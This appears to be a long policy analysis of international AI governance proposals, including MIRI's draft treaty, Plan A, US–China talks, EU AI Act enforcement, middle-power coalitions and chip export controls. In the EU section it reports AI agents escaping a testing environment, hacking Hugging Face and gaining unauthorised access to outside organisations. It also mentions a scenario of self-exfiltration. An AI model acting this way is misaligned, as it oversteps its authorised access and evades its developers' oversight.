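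MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign all of this at once. It proposes stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building, and add limits as political will grows. Countries could also declare their chips in stages, starting with data centres of more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, though a slower timetable would give cheats more time to hide some. Political leaders would have to do the following:

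| When | What leaders would have to do |
|---|---|
| Before signing | Agree on early transparency measures, and find a way for Taiwan to accept inspections without joining as a state |
| On joining | Pass laws against large training runs and restricted research, and pay compensation for any chips the state takes |
| Within 120 days | Find, register and consolidate all clusters above 16 H100s |
| Every 90 days | Update the register |
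| When a violation comes to light | Impose sanctions and, in the extreme case, use force |
| Every three years | Hold a review conference |
| Possibly for decades | Keep the halt in place until alignment research has a long record of success |

Scher and colleagues state that the political will for this agreement does not exist. They also acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors. They judged the design technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, assuming that running existing models could do little to advance AI research. Once models can do much of that research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use AI, which is harder and more invasive than monitoring how they train it.

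### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A also begins with chips and inspectors, but it treats a halt as temporary. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of Plan A's text, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. It also assumes that every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States.

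In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it is losing control of events. Analysts warn that if the United States regulates alone, China will overtake it, so the president proposes a joint regime. China agrees, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and would gain from an agreement that keeps the two countries level.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the first steps are for each country to publicly declare its compute and for the whole world to pause training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, add that the companies must publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques,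 while data centres that serve customers stay private. The aim is to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let companies in several countries reach similar levels.

The two designs are nearly opposite on this point, since MIRI's draft would forbid members to publish or share the most important of these methods. Openness lets outside experts spot a dangerous technique early, but it also lets a government with hidden chips use any shortcut that is published. Plan A includes some measures to slow algorithmic progress, but Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping it altogether could require interventions that look authoritarian.

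Meanwhile, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the AI Futures Project believes they could find 98.5 percent. The chips go to licensed sites where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop.

From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable systems beneath a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Anyone in the world may use the results. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. Developers use these systems to work on alignment, keeping them in heavily guarded data centres where humans and other AI systems monitor them. These precautions are needed because nobody can yet be sure that the systems are trustworthy, but they would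 not be enough to contain a superintelligence.

In the scenario, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the systems share human aims. Human politicians keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says that this timing serves the story, and that governments should wait until 2100 if the systems advise waiting that long to be sure.

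| When | What leaders would have to do |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Propose and accept joint regulation, declare all compute and pause new training |
| Before training resumes | Negotiate the transparency rules, trace the chips and admit foreign auditors |
| Early 2030s | Raise the ceiling in step, offer other countries a share of the benefits, and pay citizens a dividend as AI takes over their jobs |
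| Mid-2030s | Stop at the level of the best humans, however tempting the next step looks |
| About 2040 | Decide that the AI systems are trustworthy and hand over the agreed powers |

An American president elected in 2028 could not do all this even in two terms. The deal would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, which the scenario handles by assuming that American leaders choose well. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the wise president exists "by narrative fiat".

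### Objections and replies

Many readers will find that stipulation implausible. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls it so fantastic that the smaller problems don't matter, and thinks only a right-wing president with firm support could make such a deal, as only Nixon could open relations with China. The blog's answer is that major political change happens in crises, when whoever has a plausible plan ready has the advantage. The plan can also be defended on the grounds that feasibility assumes somebody tries, so its feasibility is in doubt only if a willing president would fail too.

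Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that fear of a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the ceiling or who inspects sites with military links. Plan A offers Beijing access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets, meaning the deals each could get approved at home, might not overlap even if both leaders were afraid of AI.

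Supporters can reasonably reply that fear widens the range of agreements each country could ratify, since a senator who believes the AI race could kill everyone may accept a deal that leaves neither country ahead. But the plan then depends on alarm spreading well beyond the two presidents.

MIRI is less troubled by losing the lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement cedes it, but they think it is worth about six months and doubt that the winner could control what it had built. This will persuade only people who already accept their first premise. Plan A could appeal to people who don't, because it promises very fast economic growth even with the slowdown. But that growth creates a new rivalry if one country grows faster than the other. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and an equally large Chinese one by 100 percent, the American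 economy would be nine times as large after ten years. To prevent a new arms race, the two sides would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both monitor. An American president would therefore have to defend foreign oversight of the country's fastest-growing industries, which may be harder than defending a limit on training.

Both plans also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, the two governments can amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and every government gains new powers to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian leaders could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument against continuing the present race, but a weaker one against less intrusive regulation.

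Plan A spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries, but countries other than the United States and China get little real say. By the end of the plan, AI systems hold powers that no government could easily take back if it had misjudged those systems.

The last objection is that the deal may collapse and restart the race. Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. If an AI agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, a figure invented for illustration, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. This difference shows why the AI Futures Project wants to finish within a decade or two. hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that a permanent pause, called Plan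 S in the project's scenario, would almost certainly fall apart and might restart the race under worse conditions. A long pause also gives more time to a government that has hidden some chips. The project estimates that a country training AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

MIRI's draft treaty would limit chip production and keep chips where others can see and disable them, which is meant to make the treaty's collapse less dangerous. Scher and colleagues still concede that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

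The timing of a collapse also matters. If MIRI's research ban had held until the collapse, the race would restart roughly where it stopped. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, both countries would already have genius-level AI and a public record of how to build it. They would also have several years of alignment research, but very little time to use it before one side built more advanced AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

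Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The September summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel had no starting date. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

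The two governments describe the arrangement differently. Washington calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, which it says both leaders agreed to use. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he presented it as a contribution to global governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had narrower topics in mind, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

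Even the incident channel would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues that is a reason to keep racing.

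It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue held its November round. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

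Before that meeting, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", and promised not to allow anything that would stifle the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation.

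Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

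Xi sounds more open to a deal, but his remarks include no offer to limit what Chinese companies may build. In July he urged countries to use open-source AI, and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. MIRI's draft would require him to give up much of this open-source programme, while Plan A's published algorithms would suit it better.

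At a press conference back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the two remarks are consistent, since governments can warn each other about accidents without slowing down. Both designs require much more than the announced terms, which put no limit on training, do not require either side to declare its chips and admit no inspectors to data centres. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips.

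A dialogue and an incident channel would fit the first stage of MIRI's plan, which calls for confidence-building and transparency. They might lead to further stages if officials learn to trust each other's reports, and the incident channel would be worth having even without that trust. But neither president's statements in November commit him to a second stage.

As of early December, the next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami later in the month, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Some other governments are impatient. On 18 November the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said it was past time to develop international rules.

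## Coalitions of willing governments

Governments that already agree on how to handle frontier AI could adopt common rules now and let others join later. Such a coalition doesn't need approval from two thirds of the US Senate or trust between the US and China. Supporters argue that it would reduce some of the risk immediately, and they expect it to grow as outsiders come to trust it or find the disadvantages of staying out too great.

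### Many bodies instead of one

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor observed that no single treaty governed climate policy. Governments had built a loose set of institutions with different members and purposes. Keohane and Victor called this a regime complex and thought it could adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty.

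Elinor Ostrom had reached a similar view by studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The people who used them often made and enforced workable rules without a central authority. She used the term "polycentric" for systems with many independent centres of decision. In the arrangements that lasted, users could usually monitor each other, as farmers can when a neighbour takes too much water. A government cannot easily tell what AI models a foreign company is training.

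The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that different institutions will build scientific understanding of AI, set standards, share the technology's benefits and protect collective security. None would have authority over the others, and each could have its own members. For example, a UN body open to every state might assess the science while a few states with advanced AI coordinate on security. According to the paper, binding treaties are impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so governance would begin with declarations and voluntary standards that organisations could later build into their rules.

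The same looseness has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it is harder to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied states can also turn to a friendlier forum or found a rival one. The Carnegie Endowment cites the governance of cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left it extremely fragmented.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, would start smaller still, with a national scheme, an agreement between two countries or a group of AI companies. Their procedures would not have to be identical, only compatible enough to connect later. He proposes a registry of planned responses to AI emergencies. A public authority would describe scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers,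 infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

Mengesha supports this with experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among people who would have preferred to cooperate. He attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the others would do, which a registry would reduce. He concedes that companies may file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and suggests making them post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. Even with bonds, the registry would mainly prepare its members for an accident and would not limit what anyone builds.

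### A club that penalises outsiders

Voluntary cooperation encourages free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without making its own. To counter this, the economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) a club whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus tested the proposal in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins a coalition only if it gains by joining. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of around $25 a ton, tariffs of a few percent could sustain a large coalition. At much higher carbon prices, small tariffs were not enough, because joining cost more than paying them.

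Suppose meeting the club's carbon price would cost a country $8 billion a year. If the country exports goods worth $300 billion to members, a 3 percent tariff that falls entirely on its exporters costs it $9 billion, so joining costs less. If it exports only $100 billion to members, the tariff costs $3 billion and it stays out. Each new member raises the penalty for countries still outside, because more of their exports face the tariff, so a club that starts with large markets can grow quickly.

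An AI club would need something to take the tariff's place:

| What members could withhold | Who controls it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to their markets | The EU and other countries with many paying customers | Members lose the use of the models they exclude |
| Chips and the machines that make them | Firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States | The suppliers depend on American technology, customers or protection |
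| Advanced models | Mostly the United States and China | The states that the club wants to influence hold most of this leverage themselves |

Market access is the closest substitute. A developer might make a profit of 100, with 20 coming from the EU and 25 from other countries willing to join a club (the figures are invented). It will accept a testing rule that costs 8 to keep the EU market alone. It will accept a rule that delays its models and costs 30 only if the whole club imposes it. If a rule would cost more than 45, for instance by stopping its next generation of models, the developer does better to leave all of those markets.

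Nordhaus found the same pattern with carbon prices. Moderate penalties can support moderate demands, so an AI club could probably obtain testing and incident reports but would struggle to secure a halt. The club may be even weaker than the comparison with tariffs suggests. A government can set a tariff at 2 percent or 5 percent and collects the revenue, whereas shutting out a leading AI model deprives its own businesses of a tool their competitors abroad still have. The developer's calculation also leaves out its home government, which may value winning the race far more than the company values European sales.

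### What the EU has done with its market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's influence over companies and governments elsewhere. Foreign companies follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and often apply them worldwide because following one standard is cheaper. Other governments may then copy the rules.

The EU AI Act is the main test of this approach in AI. It places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). These duties took effect in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself and restrict their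 access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

A fine of 3 percent of turnover looks much like Nordhaus's tariff. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the fine would be €1.5 billion, which is more than most testing would cost but possibly less than the company would lose by holding back a model while competitors release theirs. The power to restrict market access is therefore the stronger threat, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

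So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

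The harder cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

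Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a company could run its most dangerous experiments without being covered by the Act, as long as it had not yet offered the model for sale.

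On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. She told reporters that the Commission always requests information first and could still open investigations (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

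The Commission also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and the EU hopes to have more capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is built into products that other laws already regulate. These delays do not affect the duties on frontier developers, but they show that the EU will relax its rules when it fears for its competitiveness. It has also added at least one rule, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026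 and carries fines of up to 7 percent of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

Chatham House finds that the Brussels Effect has not yet appeared in AI, because many governments that might have copied the EU have turned to softer rules or to deals with Washington or Beijing. The effect on companies has been stronger. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, though X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that tests a model thoroughly for Europe has also tested it for everyone else, because the model is the same. But if the rules become too costly, the company can keep the model out of Europe and continue developing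 it.

### Proposals for middle powers

Most recent proposals try to unite middle powers in a coalition with a larger market than the EU's, or with more political weight. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and Norway that have some influence over AI but cannot match the United States or China.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) wants the EU to found a treaty organisation solely to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. Its agreement would leave out human rights and constitutional principles to attract governments with very different values. Companies as well as states would be members. The organisation's leverage would come from application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Providers of the most capable APIs would sign a contract with the organisation, and those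 that broke its safety standards could lose access.

Bayer concedes that nothing physical limits the number of APIs, so the organisation would have to create the bottleneck by law. Anyone with enough hardware could also run a downloaded model without an approved connection. The scheme would work best on companies that sell online access to their models, which are already the easiest for governments to regulate.

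On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

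The call is not binding and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States should enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This is a fair criticism of the proposed institution, but governments could act on the call's other two demands before it exists.

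Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have made the proposal closest to a Nordhaus club for AI. In an October commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. The governments would also pool money for research, share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. LaForge and Orr want an agenda ready for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva, including limits that frontier developers must not cross.

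France and Britain signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, where the reach of the EU AI Act is in dispute. However, the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out.

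Britain may have the best opportunity to take this further. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead efforts towards a global agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges the government to coordinate other middle powers and to specialise in AI security.

### The institute network and the United Nations

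Some of the institutions needed for such a coalition already exist. Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members included the United States but not China. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests of AI models, including tests in several languages and tests of agents, to learn how to get results that countries can compare. The Paris signatories want it to help make evaluation methods and results available to more countries.

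Common testing methods are useful even if no further government joins, because regulators cannot enforce a testing rule until they agree on what counts as a test. But the network of institutes has no authority over developers, so an institute that finds a dangerous capability must persuade the developer to respond or refer the matter to a government that can compel a response.

The UN includes both the United States and China, but its AI bodies are advisory. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. The panel may give governments a common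 account of the dangers, which the Carnegie Endowment regards as a precondition for cooperation. The Dialogue can bring rivals together, but it cannot require anything of them. Chatham House warns that because the UN works by consensus, talks there tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept.

### Whether the host states can ignore a coalition

The main objection to a coalition of willing governments is that it does not include the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements when it could regulate them at home, and that Beijing cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. Middle powers, it adds, tend to care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it.

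The host states can also retaliate. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". In June 2026, after the United States cut access to AI, Virkkunen protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026)). She has since said that the EU aims to make advanced models safe while ensuring that Europeans can use them. A government that badly wants a model will find it hard to threaten to exclude the company that makes it.

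Supporters can answer that companies do not always do what their governments want. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, and both gave documents to the AI Office before it formally demanded them. They want European customers, and they may prefer one set of tests to a different set in every country. This argument is convincing for measures that require little sacrifice from developers. It is much weaker for restraint, because a developer that gave up its lead to satisfy Europe would lose far more than European revenue.

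Another reply is that a coalition could use the chip supply chain as leverage. Advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and Japanese and South Korean suppliers of materials and memory. If these four governments acted together, they could slow frontier AI in both the United States and China. Their threat to do so would have to be believable, though, and they rely on the United States for their security. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over who can buy them.

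Washington is already organising these suppliers for its own purposes. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains as part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). Several of these governments have also backed the September call or the Paris Declaration. They are unlikely to cut off chips to the United States, which leads their supply-chain alliance, but they might ask for concessions in return for their cooperation, such as early access to models for testing or prompt reports of incidents. Anton Leicht, a scholar cited by Chatham House, argues that agreements based on what each country can supply may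 eventually prove more durable than those based on shared values.

A coalition's options without the host states therefore depend on the kind of measure. In Hirshleifer's terms, contributions to testing and incident reporting add up, so the work of twenty governments is useful even if two large ones stay away. A halt to frontier training depends on the weakest contributor, and a coalition without the United States and China has hardly any frontier training to stop. Strict rules inside the coalition might move work elsewhere, which is known as leakage.

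### China's objection to exclusive groups

China objects to coalitions of this kind on principle. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report from a Chinese-led programme, calls for a framework centred on the UN. It argues that technological blockades make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The Chinese delegate who criticised American chip controls at the Security Council made the same argument. China has also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

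China has an interest in making the objection, since it would lose most from an effective blockade and has more support in the UN than in a club of American allies. But Beijing may well trust Washington less if it sees safety standards as another way to hold China back.

A coalition can reduce this problem by staying open to any government that accepts its rules. The September call and the Paris Declaration both invite new signatories, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks Britain was prudent to include China in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Openness is harder to reconcile with a Nordhaus club, which grows by penalizing non-members. Even if China could join such a club on equal terms, it would probably regard the penalties as coercion, especially if members had written the rules without it. A coalition that shares tests and incident reports could admit China with little sacrifice by either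 side, but it would have no penalty to impose if China declined.

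## One leading state acting alone

A government that cannot get others to agree may still be able to reduce AI risk by acting alone. The United States is best placed to try, since it has most of the leading developers and its laws apply to advanced chips made abroad. It could stay ahead of its rivals, deny them compute, or threaten to disrupt any project that might give a rival lasting dominance. None of these options requires other governments to sign anything, so they look much more feasible than a treaty.

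### Staying ahead

The Trump administration argues that restraint would hand the lead to China. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because China was far behind. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and saw no reason for the leading country to open up its technology to the other.

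Some people who worry about AI safety also want an American lead, because the government could use the extra time for safety work, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. A country that is 18 months ahead could spend a year making its systems controllable and still finish six months before its rival. With no lead, taking that year would let the rival finish first, perhaps with a less careful design.

A government that wants to use its lead for safety work has to know how long that lead is. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of current thinking on AI deterrence, believe that the United States and China are probably only months apart. If the true lead is six months, a government that relies on Trump's estimate and takes a year over safety will finish six months after its rival has caught up. A cautious government would therefore take no longer than the lowest credible estimate of its lead, which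 may be very short. Theft could also eliminate the lead suddenly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax".

The lead may also look most valuable just when the leading state should use it to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI systems can help build smarter ones, so a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. A government that believes this has a strong reason to press on once AI begins to speed up AI research, which is also when many safety researchers would most want it to slow down. Trump has promised to keep the lead but has not said what would make him slow down, so the safety argument for having a lead supports a policy that nobody has adopted.

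### Denying rivals compute

A state can also protect its lead by slowing everyone else. Compute is the easiest input to frontier AI to withhold, because advanced chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, while anyone can copy software. A country that loses access to any of these companies must build a substitute, smuggle the chips or rent them abroad.

An export control makes it illegal to send certain goods to certain places or customers without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for chips. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the United States also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. For advanced AI chips, this authority is worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.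 BIS can also put a company on its Entity List. The company then needs a licence to buy American technology, and officials refuse it by default.

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it extended them to less powerful chips and to more countries through which buyers might reroute shipments. It also brought its limits on chipmaking tools closer to those of Japan and the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it tightened controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

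The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide, capped the number of chips many countries could receive, and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. The older controls on China remained.

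In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Alibaba could buy 75,000 of them and Tencent twice as many, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore show how far the administration was willing to relax the controls, though they don't show how much compute China gained.

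### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

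US authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that the American inquiry began in 2024 but the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company more than a year earlier.

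Renting chips is a different problem from smuggling them, because the chips stay outside China and a Chinese company uses them over the internet. The practice was publicly known by January 2025, when the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as one of the largest customers of American cloud companies and pointed to the rapid growth of data centres in Malaysia (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*).

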